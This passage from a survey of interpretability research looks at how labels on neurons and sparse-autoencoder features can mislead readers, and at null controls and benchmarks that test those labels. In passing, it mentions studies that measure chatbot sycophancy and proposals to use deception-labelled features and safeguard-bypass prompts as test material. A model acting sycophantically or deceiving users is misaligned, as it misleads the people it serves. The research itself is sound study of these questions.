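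Even people who find a good word for a feature may not know when it is active. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21 people and two SAE features from a vision model. They later excluded five people whose descriptions were missing or very vague. For each feature, participants saw five bird photos, each divided into 16 patches marked as having low, medium or high activation. They described what the feature responded to, without seeing anyone else's label, and then predicted the activation of every patch in ten new photos.

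Most participants correctly named tree branches for one feature and water for the other. But the correlation between their predictions and the real activations averaged only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. Google's language model Gemma, working from written captions of the patches, did better on both (0.66 and 0.88). Even if "water" is a good label, a reader can't tell from it whether a few ripples at the edge of a patch should count as low or medium activation.

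The test was also fairly easy, because half of the new photos were among those that activated the feature most strongly and the other half were random. Photos that looked like water but didn't activate the feature would have been a harder test of whether people knew its limits. The study also covered only two features, so its results can't show how well people understand vision features in general.

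### Displays of named traits and features

Two recent studies gave people names for directions or features inside a model. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support. Before chatting with it, they predicted its behavior on eight scales, including one from sycophantic to honest. The researchers compared these predictions with scores computed from the model's activations.

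To score empathy, for example, they had a small language model respond with and without empathy, then subtracted its average activations without empathy from its average activations with empathy. The score measured how far the activations at the end of a participant's instructions pointed in the resulting direction.

Participants' expectations differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. However, they compared expectations with activations rather than with what the chatbots wrote. The scores also measured some traits better than others. In a check on instructions written to express a trait at five strengths, the intended strength explained 90 percent of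 the variation in the score for the best-measured trait and 34 percent for hallucination.

Participants who expected more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings to the scale of the scores may have made expectations look more extreme than they were. The finding that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits may therefore partly reflect differences in how people used the scale.

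The names may have caused confusion. The display used "honest" for the opposite of "sycophantic", but a chatbot that contradicts its user with a falsehood is neither. A reader who sees a high "honest" score could easily conclude more than the underlying direction supports.

After giving their expectations, about half the participants saw a chart of activation scores for named traits. The others saw the trait names and definitions without scores. The study therefore tested the effect of showing the scores, not the effect of the names, which everyone saw. Participants who saw the chart found it helpful (6.0 out of 7 on average) and later reported more trust in their chatbot than the other group did (5.6 against 5.1). But they didn't revise their instructions significantly more often than the other group, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar scores.

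The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. The difference was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), and it was the only significant one among ten comparisons of the groups' questionnaire answers. Even with no real effects, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much their trust changed during the study. Still, people liked the chart, and it may have increased their trust without improving any measured decision. This is a reason for caution about treating people's ratings of how helpful feature labels are as evidence that the labels work.

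Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they investigated errors made by CLIP, as reported in *From Attribution to Action*. The participants used a tool that listed the SAE features that contributed most to a prediction, each with a short automatically generated description and example images. One error came from misleading text placed on an image. In the other, replacing a man with a woman led the model to predict a lower-status job.

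Participants first worked from this list and could later also steer the features. One who trusted the explanations before steering said they were "very consistent with what I saw and with the prediction". After steering, six of the eight participants based their trust on how the model responded when they changed a feature. Everyone steered second, so practice may have contributed to this shift.

Four participants found the feature descriptions confusing, while seven valued the example images. Still, seven looked through the descriptions and images for suspicious features to investigate. This suggests another way labels can mislead, since people might never be suspicious enough of a feature with an innocent-sounding label to steer it. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because Labarta and colleagues always showed the descriptions and never changed them.

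Every participant corrected both errors, including one who fixed the first without noticing the misleading text or identifying the responsible feature. Successful steering therefore didn't require a correct interpretation.

### What nobody seems to have tested

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that randomly assigned labels to neurons or SAE features and measured what people concluded. Searches of preprints, where most interpretability research appears, found none, though one could exist elsewhere.

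*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) comes closest to testing how a label's wording affects people's understanding of a neuron. Crowdworkers saw the ten images that most activated a neuron, then rated the fit of four labels, each from a different labelling method. This varied the wording while keeping the neuron the same, as an experiment on labels should. But each person saw all four labels together and only judged their fit, so the ratings can't show how someone who had seen just one label would have understood the neuron.

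Studies have asked people for several kinds of judgment. The 100 participants in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) rated how well labels fitted neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people saw no labels and chose which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing. For *C2R* (2026), three people wrote their own labels for 30 SAE features from a language model and each made 450 predictions about when the features would be active, which, unlike ratings of fit, are either right or wrong.

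### The missing experiment

In the basic design, people see a feature's own label, a label borrowed from another feature, or no label, and then predict the feature's activity. The design needs a fourth group that sees a neutral code such as "feature 20817". All four groups would know what share of the labels was accurate, and would study the same ten passages that activate the feature, with the active words highlighted. They would then read new passages and estimate the probability that each activates the feature.

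Many of the new passages should be near misses, where the feature's activity doesn't match its label. For example, the feature labelled "the concept of a buffer" is also active on "Buffy". The table shows four kinds of passage for this feature. The third row is correct only if the feature stays inactive when a passage describes a buffer without using the word, which the researchers would need to check.

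| New passage | Does the label fit? | Is the feature active? | Mistake made by following the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buffer between two armies | Yes | Yes | None |
| An episode of *Buffy* | No | Yes | Missing present structure |
| An empty strip of land that keeps two armies apart | Yes | No | Seeing absent structure |
| A recipe for soup | No | No | None |

Asking for probabilities would show how confident people are in their mistakes. If someone gives a probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't, their penalty could be

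$$(p - y)^2.$$

A person who is 90 percent sure that an inactive feature is active gets a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who is 50 percent sure. A label that made people more confident but no more accurate would tend to raise the average penalty on near misses.

The feature's own label, "buffer", might improve predictions for the passage about the two armies but worsen them for the *Buffy* passage. The test would contain far more near misses than ordinary text does, so to judge whether the label helps overall, the researchers would have to weight each kind of passage by how often it normally occurs.

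The neutral code would separate the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of having any label. If people did better with "buffer" than with "feature 20817", the word's meaning would be responsible. If they were more confident with the code than with no label, having a name would itself have affected them. Any name might suggest that the passages have one thing in common, even when the feature is polysemantic. The code serves the same purpose as McDermott's meaningless name G0034.

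Comparing a borrowed label with the code would show how much a wrong label can sway people despite the evidence. If people see "song titles" above ten passages about buffers and then expect the feature to be active on song titles, they are trusting the label over the passages. If they predict as well as the group with the code, wrong labels may do little harm while readers can see good examples. To find out what happens without the examples, the researchers could remove the ten passages before the test for half of each group. The label could stay on the screen because, unlike highlighted words, it is the same for every new passage and can't give away an answer.

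The experiment would need many features, because a result from only two might not hold for others. With 40 features and 400 participants who each judged 12, about 30 people would see each feature in each of the four conditions. The researchers should choose the features at random, since picking only those with bad labels would make labels look worse than they are. Crowdworkers would be easiest to recruit, but testing a separate group of interpretability researchers would show whether experience protects people from misleading labels.

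Asking participants to predict activations would test how well they understand when a feature is active, but not what they infer about the model from its activity. To test those inferences, researchers could have two groups read a conversation in which a model accurately summarises the detective novel with the lying butler. Both groups would be told that a certain feature was active during the summary and shown the same example passages for it, but one group would see the feature labelled "deception" and the other would see a neutral code. The researchers would then ask how likely it is that the model was deceiving its user. A consistent difference between the groups' answers would come from the word "deception".

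## Patterns that change with the examples shown

Everyone in the proposed experiment would study the same ten passages for a feature, but in ordinary research the passages come from whichever dataset the researcher uses. A different dataset can lead to a completely different label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) first clearly demonstrated this.

### Neuron 221

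BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, the team took the list of 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at a marker placed before the first word. They call each position in the list a neuron, although strictly it is a coordinate of the layer's output and not a computing unit inside the layer. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list for one sentence and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction, the sentence's activation along that direction is

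$$\langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{v} \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{768} x_i v_i.$$

For neuron 221, $\mathbf{v}$ has a 1 in position 221 and zeros everywhere else, so the activation is simply the 221st number.

The team first looked at 164,246 questions from the question-and-answer website Quora. The sentences that activated neuron 221 most included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only these results would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles". But in 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about subjects such as a football stadium and the Battle of Britain, and the examples in the paper all begin with a date. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

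To find out how common this was, team members looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (which mixes all 768 numbers in random proportions), or ten sentences picked at random. The sentences came from the three sources above and a further sample of Wikipedia. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

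| Ten sentences shown | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons would probably have shown one too. (Researchers have since run similar comparisons on entire networks with random weights.)

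The 14 percent for random sentences counts only the sets where both people saw a pattern. Individually, they saw one in 19 of 58 judgements, or about a third. This figure is more relevant to someone who labels a neuron alone.

Across the four datasets, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They merged equivalent descriptions by hand, so someone using stricter or looser criteria would have reached a different number. The case of neuron 221 doesn't depend on that count, because no reasonable reader would merge song titles and briefcases into one concept.

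The annotators wrote the descriptions themselves, and nobody saw a misleading one. The study therefore shows how a careful person could write "song titles" in good faith after seeing consistent examples, but it doesn't measure how that description would affect a reader.

### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators. BERT's arrangement is like a map where each sentence is a point, similar sentences are close together, and each dataset is an island. A neuron is a direction on this map, say east, and a sentence's activation is how far east it lies.

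The ten sentences from a dataset that lie farthest along a direction in embedding space are often close together, so they have similar meanings. The top ten sentences from another dataset also cluster together but share a different meaning. A person who looks only at sentences from Quora could conclude that the direction represents song titles, even if it has no fixed meaning across the whole space.

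The sentences do cluster by dataset. A simple classifier could use the 768 numbers to identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. The team also compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in each pair of datasets, and the two ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, even the weakest of one dataset's top ten activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other dataset. A "top-activating example" from one dataset may therefore be ordinary compared with sentences from another.

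The evidence that local clusters produce these patterns is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap between the two sets of distances was 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0004$). The team concludes that the patterns come primarily from local clusters. This seems too strong for an overlap of less than 3 percent, although the measure may run low because each comparison uses few distances.

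Some sentences lie so far from the rest that they are extreme in many directions. One Quora question, about Snoop Dogg's slang in a Dr. Dre song, was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. Someone labelling those neurons one by one might conclude that many of them respond to song lyrics. Such outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the team removed the most distant 10 percent of sentences.

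The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns after looking at 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns after looking at 25 directions.

None of this means that BERT's directions are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the model could represent a concept:

- A *global* concept becomes more common as you go east from anywhere on the map.
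- A *dataset-level* concept becomes more common as you go east on one island, but not elsewhere.
- A *local* concept is a cluster, like a village of mathematics questions, and no direction leads to steadily more mathematics.

To look for global concepts, they divided each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. They did this for every pairing of a neuron with one of 915 common words. In a single dataset, between 23 and 30 percent of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed one in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce in all four, so some global directions exist, but most of the trends found in one dataset did not appear in all the others.

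The words that most often passed in all four datasets included "can", "is", "are" and "she". A person reading ten vivid sentences about songs or wars is unlikely to notice that they contain slightly more pronouns than usual. The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* likewise named subjects and overlooked plural nouns. Top examples can therefore lead people to see a concept the neuron doesn't encode and miss a duller one that it does.

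The study covers only the final layer of one early model, apart from an informal look at two earlier layers. It also predates the use of SAEs on language models.

### Coffee and coffins

SAE features can also look different when tested on other text. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each of the model's 32 layers has its own SAE with about 32,000 features, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

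The researchers began with a feature that behaved as its label suggested. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they raised its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Feature 30028 in layer 29 has a similar label, "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When given an unfinished sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally wrote about a coffin. When the researchers lowered the feature's activation, the model used alternatives such as "casket" instead. The activation on "coffin" and the change in wording both fit a feature for a string of letters better than a feature for a drink. Similarly, a feature labelled with the word "Morocco" was active on "morsel" and "morals".

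Unlike neuron 221, the layer 29 feature has a simple description that covers all these examples, namely the letters "coff". The explainer model probably missed it because coffee appears much more often than coffins in ordinary web text, though Ronge and colleagues didn't check which examples the model had received. If most of the examples were about coffee, "the drink" and "the letters" would fit about equally well, and the drink is the more natural description.

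Another label mentions "drinks, particularly wine and coffee". That feature was active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It seems to depend on the surrounding phrase rather than on the common drinks in its label. The feature with the label about climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens, so a reader who saw it in a list of active features would learn almost nothing about the text.

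Labels were also a poor guide to how features differ. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different parts of a passage about coffee and affected the model's output differently. Within layer 18, five features had labels about coffee, with variations such as café culture or cultural significance. For each one, the researchers chose ten words or phrases to match its label. If the variations in the labels reflected real differences between the features, each set should have activated its own feature most strongly, but only two of the five did. The test was small, but a researcher who picked the "cultural significance" feature because of its name would have had little reason to expect it to behave differently from the other four.

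### Which features get into papers

Ronge and colleagues argue that published demonstrations tend to show the cleanest features, which leaves readers unsure how many features are less clean. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is memorable partly because its label fits so well. Someone who knows SAEs mainly through such examples may trust a label like "references to coffee" more than they should, even if every published example is accurate.

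The same objection applies to Ronge and colleagues' own examples. The 32 SAEs contain about a million features, and more than 150 of the labels mention coffee, so anyone could find a dozen excellent labels or a dozen terrible ones. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not representative, but reply that if a method is meant for safety-critical work, even a few easily found failures are cause for concern. That standard is fair for someone who wants to rely on one particular feature, but it doesn't measure how often labels fail.

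A random sample avoids the problem, and the Golden Gate Bridge paper includes one. Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus label and score 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons. The features did significantly better on average, so the claim that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons doesn't rest on a few hand-picked examples. Many of the features could still have bad labels, though, because the result only shows that features do better than neurons on average.

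What readers need is the share of features whose labels pass a stated test. This isn't hard to estimate. With a random sample of $n$ features and a true share $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is at most 5 percentage points when $n = 100$. A paper could describe its Golden Gate Bridge feature in detail and give this figure next to it.

### Testing on several datasets

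The choice of text became relevant again in late 2026, when researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one language model have a single main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model using these descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

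Four days later, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), replied that everything depends on which prompts and documents Goodfire used. People want interpretability to help them anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, odd tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to run these tests but doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions would fail them.

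The "coff" feature shows how much the choice of text could matter. Suppose that 2 percent of the passages that activate it are about coffins and the rest are about coffee, and that a test mixes these with an equal number of random passages that mention neither. Someone using the label "coffee" to predict which passages activate the feature would miss only the coffin passages and score 99 percent. If half the activating passages were about coffins, as they might be in a collection of ghost stories, the score would fall to 75 percent, even though the feature and the label were the same.

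Tigges and colleagues partly address this. Their descriptions also allowed a model to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that strongly activates the neurons, even outside that collection. The result doesn't rule out other triggers that a description omits. For example, one of their neurons responds to Colorado but also, rarely, to tornadoes.

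A simplified version of a model, like a label, can be accurate on one dataset and inaccurate on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match nested brackets, then compressed part of each model's internal representation to make it easier to study. Even with only four dimensions left, the compressed version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed version often disagreed with it. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. A researcher who studied only the simplified versions would underestimate how well the original generalizes in the first case and overestimate it in the second. An SAE is also an approximation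 fit to particular data, although Friedman and colleagues didn't test one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend that researchers test their interpretations on several datasets. Listing the top examples separately for each dataset would reveal the disagreement that pooling could hide. Activations often run higher in one dataset than in another, so the top ten examples from a pool could all come from a single dataset and again suggest one neat label.

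A neuron may still have a consistent role when different datasets suggest different labels for it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Texts about computer security and texts about the Bible would suggest unrelated labels for this neuron. An automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

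Agreement across datasets can also mislead if they all share the same gap. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to make the study of AI more scientific, therefore calls for controlled changes to the text. An interpretation should still predict the model's behaviour when the supposed mechanism remains but the shortcuts that could imitate it are removed. A coffee feature can be tested on "espresso", which refers to coffee without the letters "coff", and on "coffin", which contains those letters but has nothing to do with coffee. The layer 18 feature passes the espresso test and is also active on a Japanese passage about coffee, which doesn't contain those letters.

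## Labels on random networks and random features

A label that stays accurate on new text, as "coffee" does for the layer 18 feature, describes when a feature is active. Readers may also conclude that the network learned the concept in the label. Researchers can test that conclusion with a null control, which applies the same labelling method to a network that has learned nothing. If the labels are just as convincing there, convincing labels alone are not evidence of learning.

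*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known neuroscience study from 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed predictive by chance.

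The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some measures of its activations correlated weakly with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. But labels can also score far better than chance and still no better than labels for a random network, and the correction would not detect that.

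### Labelling networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the activations of the ordinary trained model and of three random versions:

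- The model as it was before training began.
- The trained model with every weight replaced by a random number. The random numbers had the same mean and variance as the weights they replaced.
- The same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network.

They also made a control on which any labelling method should fail. Each time a token appeared, the trained model received a new list of random numbers in its place, so two occurrences of "coffee" had nothing in common.

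Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the labels, much as in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. In the main test, the model was given passages with some tokens marked and used the label to classify whether the marks were in the right places. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also approximated the activations of the trained and random versions about equally well. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, so the labels there carried some information about training. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues also found in 2023 that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

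The control shows that the scorer didn't approve every label. The labels on random networks scored well because they correctly predicted when the features were active. For example, one feature in a random network was active on the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size.

Other labels went well beyond what the examples supported. A feature in layer 20 of a fully random network got a label about people or entities "having authority over something". The active token in all its top examples was "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Someone who read only the label might conclude that the network represents power or ownership, although its weights are random.

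The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that the average scores missed. In the random networks, most features were active on one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

The entropy is zero when all the activation falls on one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

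High entropy doesn't make a feature abstract, however. The control's features had high entropy throughout because they were active on unrelated tokens. A feature is more likely to represent an abstract concept if it is active on varied tokens and its label predicts them. Heap and colleagues found such features only in the trained models.

One of these was active on parts of surnames and had a label score of 0.90. Its label mentions only surnames, but its five example passages are all about actresses, including Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. The feature may therefore be more specific and more interesting than its label suggests. That would be the opposite of the error with "Stark", where the label made a simple feature sound abstract. Two examples are too few to tell how often either error happens, but both make trained and random networks look more alike.

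The study covers one family of models, and Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. They conclude that a high average label score can't show that SAEs find anything in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

### Why a random network can have good labels

A random network has learned nothing about language, but it can pass on structure that is already in the text it receives. Any sentence uses only a few of the words in the language, and the same words come up again and again.

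Heap and colleagues show how with a simple model. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a long list of numbers that describes a piece of text, with one position for each word or topic. Almost all the numbers are zero, because few words or topics are present at once. Suppose that the network receives a compressed version, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where each column of $D$ is the direction for one position. A random layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$ of random weights:

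$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z}) = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The result combines the same few items in $\mathbf{z}$, but with new directions. If an SAE could find a direction for "small" before the random layer, it may well find one afterwards. The label would be accurate in both cases, but it would describe the text, not anything the layer had learned.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with such a step, SAEs needed fewer active features to approximate the output than to approximate the input. The same happened when they replaced the word vectors with random noise. Random networks may therefore add some of the sparseness that SAEs are trained to find, as well as preserving what is in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

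*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes experiments that separate what a network's layers add from what was already in their input. They use probes, which are simple classifiers or predictors trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. After the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights, the figure was still about 38 percent. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones by the end of the network. The difference between them is the evidence that the layers had learned something about geography. (The embeddings came from the trained model, so the 45 percent also reflects learning, but not by the layers.)

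Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could the researchers statistically distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. In both cases, someone who compared the results only with guessing would overestimate what BERT's layers had learned.

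The same reasoning helps show which labels are good evidence of learning. A feature for the single word "coffee" is weak evidence, because a random network could easily have one. The layer 18 feature is stronger evidence, because it responds to coffee words in several languages. In a fully random network, these words would have unrelated embeddings, so a feature would be very unlikely to respond to all of them and little else. The label "coffee" could be equally accurate for both features, so a reader has to look at the examples to tell them apart.

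### Random features in a trained network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a trained network and makes parts of the SAE random instead. This tests a different conclusion, that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, then made each data point by adding together about 20 of them in varying amounts. They trained four kinds of SAE on these data, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. For each true direction $\mathbf{f}_i$, they found the most similar direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ in the SAE's dictionary:

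$$\text{recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j).$$

A value of 1 means the SAE found the direction exactly. In the more realistic version of the data, some directions were much more common than others. All four SAEs captured about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others recovered almost none.

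An SAE can therefore approximate activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in Claude's activations. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the SAEs missed 90 percent of Claude's features, because real activations may be easier or harder to take apart than these sums of independent random directions.

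In a real network, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones, mainly on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder determines when each feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder contains the features' directions. The researchers built three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
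- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can change a little, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Training adjusts the encoder freely.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights are random, so chance largely determines which text activates each feature. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then used each label to sort 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random ones. It sorted 90 percent of the passages correctly with labels from the fully trained SAE and 87 percent with labels from the soft-frozen one. Some labels from the partly random SAEs were impressive, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

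The team also ran a probing test and an editing test. The probing test classified texts by a concept, such as sentiment, using only the feature most closely related to it. The editing test changed features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its other answers about Paris. The table gives average results for one kind of SAE. Guessing would score 0.50 on the probing test.

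| SAE | Variance captured | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline matched them on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder came closest on labels and editing, and the frozen decoder on probing. Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. The scores usually favour the trained SAE, but the gaps are often small, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses these scores to show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

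The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a feature's random starting direction, training can turn it into

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. The activations in this experiment have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction is therefore very high. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of matching a given concept's direction almost exactly. This is true, but the feature could still come close enough to be useful.

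The decoder hardly matters for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active, and that depends on the encoder. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the relevant baseline. Its labels were clearly worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7, but that is still a lot for features with random triggers. With more than 70,000 features, some will match a recognisable concept by chance, just as random directions in BERT often seemed to have a pattern.

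The two studies therefore challenge different inferences. If a feature of a random network gets a good label, that label can't describe anything the network learned. In a trained network, the label on a random feature might describe something learned, because the activations still contain it, but a good label doesn't show that the network uses that feature as a unit.

### How reliable the scores are

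Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the directions in a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma, so that most features had another feature's direction. The average label score was 0.790 both before and after. An SAE with random weights and a similar number of active features scored 0.694. The label score therefore falls when features' triggers are random, but not when their directions are wrong. This is a problem for anyone who uses labels to choose a feature for steering, because steering changes the model's activations along the feature's direction.

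The experiment was part of an audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin examined six tests and recommended abandoning two, which measure how well removing a few features removes a concept. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. One also ranked an ideal SAE, which Chanin built from the right answers, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

The label score did better, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five repeat runs on one SAE. Chanin calculates that two single runs should differ by at least 0.016 before anyone relies on the difference. But the score couldn't reliably separate four SAEs that differed in only one design choice. Chanin also couldn't check it against known correct answers, because the features in artificial data have no meanings to put into words.

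These figures come from runs with 1,000 features each. With 200 features, the number Korznikov and colleagues used, the standard deviation was about 0.01. They ran the label test only once, so if their test is about as noisy, the true gap between their results of 0.90 and 0.87 could be close to zero or nearly twice the 0.03 they measured.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found that labels can score highly on a random network, this time a version of GPT-2. As an additional check, it proposes retraining the SAE from a different random start to see whether the same feature reappears. The features from the random network did not. This check is strict, however. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which repeated training runs of the same SAE shared only about 30 percent of their features. A feature that reappears is more credible, but one that doesn't may still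 reflect something the network learned.

### Treating a label as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they count errors. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\big],$$

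where $q$ is a question drawn at random from the chosen set and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The paper doesn't test this on labels, but it applies easily. A question could be whether the feature is active on a certain passage, with $D$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. $L(e)$ would then be the share of passages that a reader of the label gets wrong.

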